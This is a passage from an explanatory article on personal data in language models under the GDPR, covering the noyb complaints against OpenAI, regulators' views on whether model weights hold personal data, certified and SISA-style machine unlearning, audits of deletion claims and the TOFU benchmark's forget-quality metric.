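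The birth-date complaint was handled similarly. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority first attempted conciliation. In June 2024 OpenAI sent Schrems a reply to his access request, which noyb considered incomplete. The Austrian authority concluded in September that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the Irish authority passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit.

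Neither complaint had led to a decision by autumn 2026, so no authority had ruled on whether OpenAI must change its model. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, showed the birth-date complaint as pending two years and five months after filing, and Holmen's as pending after one year and eight months.

### Correcting, deleting and blocking

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take every reasonable step to ensure that inaccurate data "are erased or rectified without delay". This duty applies even if nobody complains. Articles 16 and 17 then give individuals two separate rights:

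- **Rectification (Article 16):** a person can have inaccurate data about them corrected.
- **Erasure (Article 17):** a person can have data about them deleted on certain grounds, for example because the organisation processed it unlawfully.

Rectification resembles updating. If OpenAI rectified Schrems's date of birth, ChatGPT would give the right date, whereas erasure would leave it with no date to give. Either might satisfy Article 5(1)(d), but the two rights are not interchangeable. For example, the former employee who wants her email removed from a model may not dispute that the email is accurate, so a correction would not help her.

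Blocking, which in research terms is a form of suppression, may satisfy neither right. A user who asks for Schrems's birthday and gets no answer still doesn't have the right date, so OpenAI has not rectified anything. If the wrong date is in the weights, OpenAI has not erased it either. noyb accepts that a hidden falsehood may do less harm than a published one, but argues that the GDPR applies equally to data that a company only processes internally.

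OpenAI seems to have offered the same remedy to others. Olejnik, a privacy researcher who made a separate complaint, wanted to know what data the company held about him and how it had obtained that data. At one point OpenAI tried to comply by blocking ChatGPT from generating data about him, which he calls "an obvious misunderstanding".

noyb's argument against blocking assumes that the false data exists somewhere inside the model. If ChatGPT instead makes up a date each time someone asks, there may be no stored date to erase, and a block would prevent the false data from coming into existence. The block would still not give anyone the right date. Whether it could count as erasure depends on whether a model's weights can contain personal data at all.

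### When a model holds no personal data

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The answer matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued in December 2024, concludes that such models are not always anonymous. Some clearly aren't, such as a model fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. For models with no such purpose, the authorities must decide case by case.

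A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used to train it, both the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about them directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident, are insignificant.

An authority has to assess both likelihoods in light of "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, a phrase from the GDPR's explanation of anonymity. The relevant factors include the training data and method, who can access the model, what other information could help identify someone, the time and money an attempt would take, and the available technology. A model that only a company's employees can use may therefore need less testing than one open to the public. The authority should also consider what would happen if someone unintentionally disclosed the model.

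Under this standard, the developer must produce evidence that the model resists a realistic adversary. It doesn't have to prove that no trace of anyone's data remains, or that no conceivable attack could recover it. The EDPB mentions tests in which someone tries to make the model reproduce training text, or to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Passing such a test shows resistance only to the attack tried. If an authority cannot confirm from the developer's documentation that its measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A model can also stop meeting the standard later, because the authority must take account of technological developments.

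A block on Schrems's name helps with only one of the two conditions. It may make a user less likely to obtain his data through a query, but it does not stop someone who has the weights from extracting the data directly. The EDPB makes the same distinction for measures that only affect a model's outputs. Elsewhere it lists output filters and techniques that try to "remove or suppress" personal data after training among the extra safeguards that a developer can adopt to reduce the impact on individuals. It does not decide whether any of these would satisfy a request under Article 17.

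The EDPB also doesn't compare the model with a retrained reference, which is the standard researchers use for erasure. The two standards can give opposite results. A model that still drafts customer replies in the former employee's style fails the researchers' standard, but with respect to her data it may pass the EDPB's if nobody could connect the style to her or extract any of her messages. Retraining without her email would meet the researchers' standard, but the new model would still not be anonymous if someone could extract another person's address from it. The EDPB's test determines whether the GDPR applies to the model as a whole, not whether the developer has honoured one person's request.

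The EDPB's approach to falsehoods is broader than technical erasure because it recognises that someone may extract inaccurate personal data that the model has inferred statistically. A wrong date of birth could therefore count against a model even if the date never appeared in the training data. However, the EDPB's conditions cover only people whose data was used in training. Holmen is probably one of them, since ChatGPT gave correct details about his family, but nobody has established where those details came from.

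### The case that weights store no personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority had taken the opposite position a few months earlier. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024) argues that a language model never stores personal data. A tokenizer splits the invented name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. The model learns how often tokens follow one another in different contexts, and the authority regards the resulting numbers as general patterns of language. It contrasts them with the data in earlier European court cases, such as a vehicle identification number, which points to a particular car and so to its owner. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

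HmbBfDI knew that researchers had made models reproduce training data, but doubted that this changed the legal position. Plausible personal details in an answer may match the training data by coincidence. To rule this out, an attacker must compare the answer with the original data, which developers rarely publish. One research team reported spending only 200 US dollars on an attack. HmbBfDI replied that this covered the queries but not the team's expertise, its time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. It also suggested that such attacks might be illegal in Germany, in which case they would not count as a reasonable means of identification.

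On this view, Schrems could still demand that OpenAI correct or erase his date of birth in ChatGPT's output, but he could not demand a change to the model. OpenAI could correct the output by having ChatGPT look the date up. The authority also concluded that if a developer trains a model unlawfully, this does not make it unlawful for another organisation to use it.

The argument that a model holds no personal data because single tokens don't identify anyone is weak. Single letters in a printed biography don't identify anyone either, but their order does. In a model, the information would lie in the relationships between tokens. The EDPB holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and applies this specifically to a model's parameters.

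HmbBfDI's point about effort is stronger, because the EDPB's test also depends on cost and time. But the need to compare output with training data is mainly a problem for researchers who want to prove that a model has memorised something. A neighbour of Holmen's doesn't need the training data to check what ChatGPT says about his home town. The developer already has the data, and the test covers means available to the developer as well as to outsiders.

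Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, makes a broader objection in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (Pesch, 2025). Pesch points out that researchers have extracted training data from all the relevant pretrained language models. With a public chatbot, a prompt beginning "Who is…", like Holmen's, can be enough. Because researchers keep attacking public models successfully, Pesch considers it highly likely or even certain that someone will identify some of the people in the data. Pesch thinks a company's specialised model may carry little risk if its own training data contains nothing personal or the company can anonymise it with reasonable effort.

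The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between the two. It accepts that a model contains some personal data, but only the small amount it memorised because the data appeared often in training. A user needs the right prompt to extract this data, so whether it counts as personal depends on how likely such a prompt is in each application.

The Hamburg authority may no longer hold its original view. Pesch, citing two independent sources, reports that it explicitly abandoned the view at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's use of personal data for AI training. In May 2025, HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warned Facebook and Instagram users that an objection could not undo past training, because current technology cannot remove the data's influence from a model. This warning is compatible with either legal view, since data can influence a model without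 remaining in it as personal data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR that could also affect the dispute. Information would count as personal data for an organisation only if that organisation itself had means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the person. This would probably make little difference to OpenAI, which has the training data, but it could matter more to a company that runs a model somebody else trained.

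### Orders to delete or retrain

European authorities can order changes to a model. According to the EDPB, they can order a developer to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. Where that is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, so an authority may consider the cost, the seriousness of the violation and whether retraining would solve the problem. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB does not think unlawful training should affect its later use.

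The best-known orders of this kind come from the United States and concern narrower systems than ChatGPT. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models developed with its users' photos. A 2022 settlement with the agency required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. Deleting a whole model avoids having to find one person's data inside it, but would be a drastic response to one wrong date of birth.

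Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of personal data over ChatGPT in 2023 and later fined the company. PPC Land reports that the court hearing OpenAI's appeal decided it on jurisdiction alone, without ruling on whether the company's training practices were lawful. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had published a final decision on violations from the months after ChatGPT's launch.

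The authorities have meanwhile examined how organisations in general handle deletion requests. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports the results of a joint action in 2025. Thirty-two authorities took part and 764 organisations responded, from small firms to multinationals, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure* (2026). Matheson's *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure* reports that nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations.

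Germany's federal data protection commissioner asked organisations how they deal with personal data inside language models. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarises 30 responses, more than half of them from business. In one sixth of the answers, respondents said that models are always anonymous, in another sixth that they never are, and in two thirds that it depends on the risk. For honouring requests for access, correction or deletion, 76% favoured measures applied to inputs and outputs, such as filters, and only 4% considered machine unlearning usable.

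Bortnikov and Gosten say that filters, and fine-tuning that teaches a model to withhold personal data, treat the symptoms but are the only practical option at present. Pesch is less pessimistic about unlearning, which she considers laborious but usually possible. But she warns that removing one person's data may make other people's easier to extract, so a filter may sometimes protect individuals adequately. Some respondents to the consultation argued that effective deletion requires removing the data from the training set and retraining the model. Others objected that this would take too many resources.

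## Deleting one person's records by retraining and by certified removal

Retraining a model without a record is the surest way to remove that record, but few developers will retrain a leading model for one person. Suppose the developer instead uses a cheaper method to remove the former employee's personnel file and email, then tells her that her records are gone. She would want proof, and it is not obvious what would count as proof. Researchers can prove removal for some kinds of model, though the proofs depend on how the developer trained the model.

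### What exact erasure requires

The developer can't test the erasure by comparing the erased model's weights with those of the retrained reference, because training involves chance. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. A difference between the two models may therefore have nothing to do with her email.

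Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, compare probabilities instead. Imagine that the developer trains on everything, erases her records, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. Each repetition produces a slightly different model, and together they show how likely each possible model is. Training thousands of times without her records gives another such distribution. Erasure is exact if the two distributions are identical. Yoon and colleagues write this as

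L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

where Θ′ is the model after erasure, Θ_R is a model trained only on the retain set R, and L(·) means the distribution of whatever is in the brackets.

Exactness in this sense is a property of the developer's method. A single set of weights is only one draw from the distribution, so it can't show that the method is exact, just as one roll can't show that a die is fair.

### Allowing a small difference

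Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, let the two distributions differ by a limited factor. Take any set T of possible models. A method achieves ε-certified removal if

e^(−ε) ≤ P(erased model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

for every T, every training set and every record. Setting ε to zero brings back exact erasure. The idea comes from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record.

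Suppose the employee's lawyer receives the finished model and wants to know whether the developer used the employee's records and then erased them, or never used them. The lawyer starts out 50% confident that the developer used them, which is odds of 1 to 1. Anything the lawyer finds in the weights can be at most e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other. If ε is 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, so the lawyer's confidence can rise to at most 2.72/3.72, or about 73%, and fall to no less than about 27%. With ε at 0.1 the ceiling would be about 52%, and with ε at 5 it would be above 99%, which is a very weak guarantee.

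The fuller version adds a second number, δ:

P(erased model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. Roughly, δ is the probability that the bound fails. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.0001 in their experiments. The example above omits δ.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. The employee's forget set holds thousands of messages. If the developer removes them one at a time, each with ε = 1, the bounds add up to a total in the thousands, which is too loose to give her any meaningful protection. She needs a single bound that covers the whole set.

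Requiring the erased model's weights to be very close to the retrained reference's is not enough, because even a small difference can reveal that the developer used the deleted record. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each training example has its own weight, which stays at zero unless that example was in the training data. A removal method that shrinks the weight almost to zero produces nearly the same model as retraining would, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't exactly zero knows that the developer used the example.

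### Splitting the data in advance

Bourtoule and colleagues propose a way to make exact erasure cheaper, called SISA training, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With 20 shards it works like this:

1. **Shard.** The developer divides the training data at random into 20 parts, so that each record is in only one.
2. **Isolate.** It trains a separate model on each shard and passes nothing between them.
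3. **Slice.** It divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one after another, and saves the weights before each new slice.
4. **Aggregate.** It sends every question to all 20 models and takes a majority vote.

When someone asks for a record to be erased, the developer finds the slice that contains it, goes back to the weights saved before that slice was added, and retrains that one model from there without the record. The other 19 models never processed the record. The guarantee is exact because the developer follows the same steps as if the record had never been in the data. The retrained reference is also a group of 20 models, which may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

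With 20 shards, one request takes at most a twentieth of the compute of a full retraining. If 20 requests arrive together, some will fall in the same shard. The probability that none of them affects a given shard is (19/20)^20, or about 0.36, so the developer has to retrain about 64% of the shards, or 12.8 on average. With 60 requests, the average rises to 19.1. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappear at about three requests per shard. Slicing helps less than sharding, because even with very many slices it makes a single request only 1.5 times faster on average.

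These figures assume that each request concerns data in one shard. If the developer had scattered the employee's messages at random, they would be in all 20 shards, and her request alone would require retraining all of them. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep each person's data in one shard from the start, which is awkward with email because a message belongs to both its sender and its recipients, and colleagues quote it in their replies. Bogen and colleagues also note that developers don't usually organise training data by the person it relates to.

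According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee of exact deletion also requires that people's requests don't depend on the models the developer has published. In practice they may well depend on them, because someone whose email a chatbot has just quoted is more likely to ask for its removal. The paper proposes choosing the shards independently of one another, which gives a guarantee that covers such requests too.

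Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices. It handled eight requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in a thousand categories, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Accuracy fell more on ImageNet because, with so many categories, each small model had too few examples of each one.

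I expect the loss to be worse for a language model, which has far more to learn than a thousand categories. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer can't apply such a method to a model already trained in the usual way, such as Llama 3 405B, and that the method requires a very large amount of computing at this scale.

### Removing a record by calculation

Guo and colleagues avoid retraining by calculating what it would have produced. Their method works for linear models, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. Training finds the weights that minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. If the loss is pictured as a bowl, the trained weights are at its lowest point. Removing a record changes the bowl's shape slightly and moves the lowest point.

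The method has three parts:

1. During training, the developer adds a random term to the loss, so that the lowest point is shifted by an amount that no outsider knows.
2. When a request comes in, it moves the weights to where the new lowest point should be: w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ. Here w* is the old set of weights, Δ is the pull that the deleted record exerted on them, and H is a matrix that describes how the bowl curves without the record. Mathematicians call this a Newton step.
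3. It calculates an upper limit on the remaining error and adds it to a running total. When the total exceeds a budget, which depends on ε, δ and the amount of noise, the developer retrains from scratch.

The small error that remains after the Newton step could reveal something about the deleted record, so the method needs enough noise that an observer can't tell this error from a random shift. If the loss function is quadratic, as in ordinary least-squares regression, the Newton step lands exactly on the new minimum and the method needs no noise.

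In one experiment, Guo and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model trained on public text, to turn film reviews into lists of features, and trained a linear model on top to judge whether each review was positive. Removing data took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining the linear model. In a similar experiment with photographs of scenes, the model could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but allowing for that many lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Unusual examples were the hardest to remove. In a test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s had changed the weights much more than neat ones.

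The film-review guarantee covers only the linear model. If one of the reviews had also been in RoBERTa's training text, its influence on RoBERTa would remain. A guarantee limited to the linear model would therefore not cover the employee's email, because the developer trained the language model itself on it.

The method can't be extended directly to the language model because it needs a convex loss, here meaning one with a single lowest point. The loss of a large neural network has many low points, and training may settle at any of them. Removing a record could have led training to a different low point, which a calculation made at the old one wouldn't show. Guo and colleagues say that their method doesn't support such losses. The size of the matrix H is another obstacle. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 6 billion parameters the developer would have to invert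 a matrix of 36 billion billion numbers. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that even for simpler models, the original method's single Newton step isn't enough when there are very many features.

The developer could instead train the whole model with differential privacy. Each record would then have little influence on the model, and Guo and colleagues point out that this satisfies their definition without any removal step. But most models trained this way are much less accurate. On house numbers, with ε at about 0.1, a fully private network got 22.7% right, compared with 71.2% for a network with private lower layers and certified removal in the last layer. Bourtoule and colleagues also object in principle, because a person who asks for erasure wants her data to have no influence, and differential privacy guarantees only that its influence is small.

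### Why the weights can't prove it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even an inspector with full access to the weights couldn't confirm a developer's claim to have retrained without a person's record. This is because the same weights can arise with or without that record.

Each training step computes how each example in a small batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Very different batches can have nearly the same average, so for a batch that included one of the employee's emails, there may be another without her records that would change the weights in almost the same way. If such a substitute exists for every step that used her records, then training without them could have led to the same model.

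Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants her brick back, the builder gives her an identical spare that another friend lent him and leaves the castle alone. If there is no identical brick, he can paint one to match.

Besides the final weights, an inspector might ask for a training log containing the saved weights and the batch used at each step. The inspector could then rerun some steps and check that they produce the weights in the log. Thudi and colleagues show how a dishonest developer could forge this log without changing the model. For every step that used the record, the developer draws many random batches from the rest of the data, calculates the update each would have produced, and logs the batch whose update is closest to the real one.

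One test of forging used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps differed from the real ones by about 0.000001, measured as a distance between weights. Larger batches made forging easier because averages over many examples are more alike. Even when the forger could choose from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error stayed below 0.0001.

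I'm not convinced that keeping the weights is harmless just because they might have come from data without her email. The forger chose the substitute batches because they imitate the effect of her email, and needed her email to find them. A developer that retrained honestly would draw its batches at random and would hardly ever arrive at the same weights. The definition of exact erasure captures this difference by comparing how likely the weights are under each method, but only if it also fixes how the training draws its data. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer who could choose the sampling freely could make the distributions match as well.

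They conclude that proof has to be based on the procedure. The developer must use a method that would remove the record if carried out correctly, and give an outsider evidence that it carried the method out. The mathematical guarantee of certified removal is therefore useful to the employee only if somebody has checked that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

Later work suggests that forging is harder than this implies. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) calculated what share of all possible records could stand in for a given one. For the simplest models, once the permitted error is small enough, that share shrinks like the error raised to the power d, where d is the number of values that describe a record. A random record would almost never work, so a forger would need unusual ones, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests. They also report two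 earlier replies to Thudi and colleagues. Baluta and colleagues found that exact forgery is unrealistic because tiny rounding errors grow during training. Suliman and colleagues found that forged batches usually produce larger errors than ordinary hardware randomness does.

These results help an auditor who can insist on a very small error. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the forged batches contained only ordinary training images, so a search for strange records would not have exposed the forgery. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes another approach and makes the developer prove each step with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two known ways of forging. All of these checks concern how the developer trained the model, so they don't change the main conclusion.

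For the employee, the best available proof of deletion would be an audited retraining on a dataset that the auditor has searched for her records. The search matters as much as the retraining, because a developer can follow the procedure perfectly and still train on her messages if a colleague's mailbox in the dataset contains them.

### Tests where no proof exists

Developers of large language models mostly rely on methods without such guarantees. One common method is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to make a passage less likely. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for language models, classifies gradient ascent as a method meant to remove knowledge. Other methods are meant only to suppress it, for example by training the model to refuse. But the survey also reviews recent findings that many of the removal methods may in effect only suppress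 knowledge. The developer therefore can't rely on a method's purpose and has to test whether the employee's records were removed or only suppressed.

The usual test is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. The simplest version compares the probability the model assigns to one of the employee's emails with the probability it assigns to similar emails that were never in the data. A more careful tester trains some models with the email and some without, and checks which group the model resembles after the erasure. If certified removal works, these attacks can gain no more than the small advantage that ε and δ allow.

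A failed attack doesn't prove that the deletion worked, because the attack may just be weak. Averages can also mislead. Most of the employee's messages are probably routine ("Thanks, see you at 3"), and a model would assign them high probability whether or not it had trained on them. An attack that does no better than chance across all her email may still succeed on the few messages that matter to her, such as one about an illness.

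Gradient ascent can also push the probability of her emails too low. If it falls far below what the retrained reference model would give them, a tester who notices this learns that the developer tried to erase them. The changed model should match the reference, which is also the idea behind forget quality in the TOFU benchmark. Another benchmark, MUSE, compares membership inference results for the changed model and a retrained one, as Yoon and colleagues describe.

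Rigorous tests of this kind take a great deal of computing, according to *From Dormant to Deleted* by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues. They cite a 2024 paper by Hayes and colleagues, whose title includes the phrase "a false sense of privacy". A tester who needs many retrained models for comparison has to repeat many times the retraining that the developer wanted to avoid.

In 2025, Siddiqui and colleagues got around this problem by using image classifiers small enough to retrain. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, and then tried to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 aeroplanes. They chose unusual aeroplanes, which a network can't easily recognise unless it has trained on them. A reference network retrained without these pictures labelled about half of them correctly. Several erasure methods brought the original network down to about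 the same level, so they had worked by a simple comparison of accuracy.

Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the networks further on the retain set alone. This relearning test, which checks whether lost knowledge returns faster than it should, was unusually strict because it included none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on those pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100% for some of the methods, while the retrained reference stayed at about 50% after the same training. Since the retain set couldn't have taught the reference to recognise these aeroplanes, the erased networks must have kept something from their original training, which fits suppression much better than erasure.

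The test was uninformative for typical aeroplanes. The retrained reference recognised almost all of them anyway, so there was no gap to look for in the erased networks. Randomly chosen pictures gave the same result, because most pictures are typical. A developer who tested erasure on a random sample of the employee's email could have the same problem.

Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far erasure moved each network's weights. The methods that failed worst had barely moved them, and a larger distance generally went with better resistance to relearning. The team then designed methods to increase this distance. One adds random noise to all the weights, then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. It resisted relearning much better than most earlier methods, but the most resistant networks were also the least accurate on new pictures.

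Distance alone can't prove erasure, since a developer could move the weights a long way and still keep the record's influence. The experiment also used small image classifiers, so its percentages are weak evidence about language models, but the test still applies to them at least in part. If the employee's phone number comes back after the developer trains its erased model on unrelated documents that don't contain the number, she has good reason to doubt the erasure. To be sure, she would need to check that a model retrained without her records doesn't also produce the number.

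### What a correctly erased model can still produce

Even if the developer retrains without her records and an auditor confirms it, the new model may still produce her phone number. This is not a failure under the definition of exact erasure.

Bogen and colleagues list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. One is that removing training data doesn't guarantee a useful change in the model's outputs. Their example is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contain no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings. When asked for Mickey Mouse, it still produces a recognisable one. Mickey Mouse appears in some of the licensed pictures, such as people's own photographs from Disney World.

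The phone number would come from a general pattern, so removing more of her records wouldn't help. Mickey Mouse comes from other pictures of the same character, so a larger forget set might help, but someone would have to decide how large. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, but removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would ruin the model for other purposes. The employee's request requires the same decision, because her forget set might include only the messages she wrote, or also the replies that quote her, or every message that mentions her name.

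A model can also infer something private about someone without any record of it. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a user gives a retrained model some public facts about a person, such as her address and age. The model combines these with what it has learned from similar people's data and correctly guesses something about her health, though none of the training data was hers. Erasing her records doesn't settle the serious question of whether such a guess wrongs her.

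Conversely, a filter doesn't remove the influence of her records on the model. Bogen and colleagues think that either retraining or a filter may be enough, depending on the complaint. Retraining may satisfy the employee if she objects only that the developer used her email without her consent. If she also wants a filter to keep her phone number from strangers, the two remedies can conflict, because the developer may have to keep a copy of the number to recognise and block it in the model's answers.

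## The TOFU benchmark of fictional authors

Building a retrained reference for the former employee's email would take too much compute just for a test. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made the comparison practical by using a smaller problem. They invented 200 authors, fine-tuned a model on information about them, and challenged researchers to make it forget some of them. Because the model learns about the authors only during this short fine-tuning, a tester can build the retrained reference with little compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining authors.

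TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, soon became a standard test. Thaker, Hu and colleagues looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge (*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, 2024). Researchers still reported TOFU scores in October 2026, for example in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026).

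### Two hundred people who don't exist

GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each author, 4,000 in all. In a trial run with 50 authors, it gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words such as "whispers" and "echoes". Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the titles from real books.

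The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions), and the other authors form the retain set. Maini and colleagues had erasure in mind, and their example is a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants to be removed from a model. The benchmark is much simpler than the employee's case because it provides a complete forget set and tests only whether a method can make the model forget it.

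### From the truth ratio to forget quality

One of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. A tester could ask the model for her genre and see whether it still gives the right answer, but a model that has learned to reply "I don't know" may still find "historical fiction" far more likely than any other genre. Maini and colleagues therefore look at the probabilities the model assigns to answers that the tester supplies. The truth ratio compares five wrong answers, such as that her genre is romance, with a paraphrase of the right one:

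truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

The exponents keep long answers from scoring lower just for being long. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase of the correct answer because fine-tuning makes the original wording unusually likely. Suppose the model gives the paraphrase a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and each wrong answer 0.3. The truth ratio is then 0.5. A model that had never been trained on anything about Montenegro might give the paraphrase 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.36, for a ratio of 0.9.

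No particular ratio counts as success, because even the retrained reference assigns higher probabilities to some right answers than to others. The tester calculates the ratio for every question in the forget set, for both the changed model and the reference, and compares the two collections of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test compares the share of each model's ratios that lie below it, and the largest difference between the two shares is the gap, D. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. A forget quality near zero therefore means that the models clearly differ, and Maini and colleagues treat a high one as a sign of strong forgetting.

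Forget quality can detect an obvious failure. Maini and colleagues found a value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared a model trained on all 200 authors with a reference model trained without 20 of them. When they compared reference models with one another on authors that neither had been trained on, the values were between 0.77 and 0.99.

Forget quality also has a weakness that Maini and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a broken model can score well. Such a model may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and its truth ratios can then resemble those of the reference. They therefore report a second score, model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. With a harmonic mean, one very low measurement sharply lowers the whole score.

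Both scores were needed to judge the four simple methods that TOFU tested, which included gradient ascent and training the model to say "I don't know". With two authors to forget, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, the usual threshold for a statistical difference. With more authors, some models reached a high forget quality, but by then they were useless. When asked about one author's future plans, a changed model began a sentence about a successful series and then repeated the word "running".

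### Why a high score is weak evidence

A low forget quality is good evidence that the changed model differs from the reference, but a high one is much weaker evidence that the two are alike, because a test with little data can miss a real difference. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) makes the general point that a test of this kind can only establish a mismatch.

The size of the difference that TOFU can miss follows from the test's formula. With n questions for each model, the result is significant at the 5% level only if

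D > 1.358 × √(2/n)

The p-value is roughly 2 × exp(−nD²), an approximation that *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) also gives. The table applies both formulas to the three forget sets.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Gap needed for a significant difference | Forget quality if the gap is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | about 0.30 | about 0.8 |
| 10 | 200 | about 0.14 | about 0.02 |
| 20 | 400 | about 0.10 | about 0.0002 |

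With 40 questions, the changed model would still pass if 32 of its ratios were below 0.6, compared with 20 of the reference's. A gap of 0.15 between the two distributions looks like excellent forgetting with two authors and complete failure with 20. The test is least sensitive for the smallest forget set, which is also the most like a real request from one person.

Researchers nevertheless often treat 0.05 as a pass mark. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) does so and finds that most methods pass when the model has to forget two authors. When it has to forget 20, only two methods pass on the paper's models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Forgetting more authors may well be harder, but a more sensitive test would produce the same pattern even if it weren't.

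An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the models differ by more than a stated margin until there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses such a test on image classifiers, with a margin of five percentage points, and remarks that unlearning researchers appear not to have used one for claims of similarity before. The test needs a lot of data. For one noisy measurement, the paper estimates that it would have needed about 40 image categories instead of ten. Someone with only 40 TOFU questions would probably have to accept a wide margin or admit that the result is unclear.

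The truth ratio is a better measure than the pass mark suggests. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared framework for running these benchmarks, proposed checking each measure on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) later compared 20 measures, and the truth ratio scored 0.947 at telling such models apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it scored only 0.234 out of 1 on a check of whether its results hold up after the changed models are trained further. A good truth ratio may therefore not last through a little fine-tuning, which matters if the weights are public.

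### Forgetting by giving a new answer

Fact editing gives a model a new answer. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing a fact is a special case of editing in which the new answer is a refusal. The paper compares five editing methods, including ROME, with four of the usual unlearning methods.

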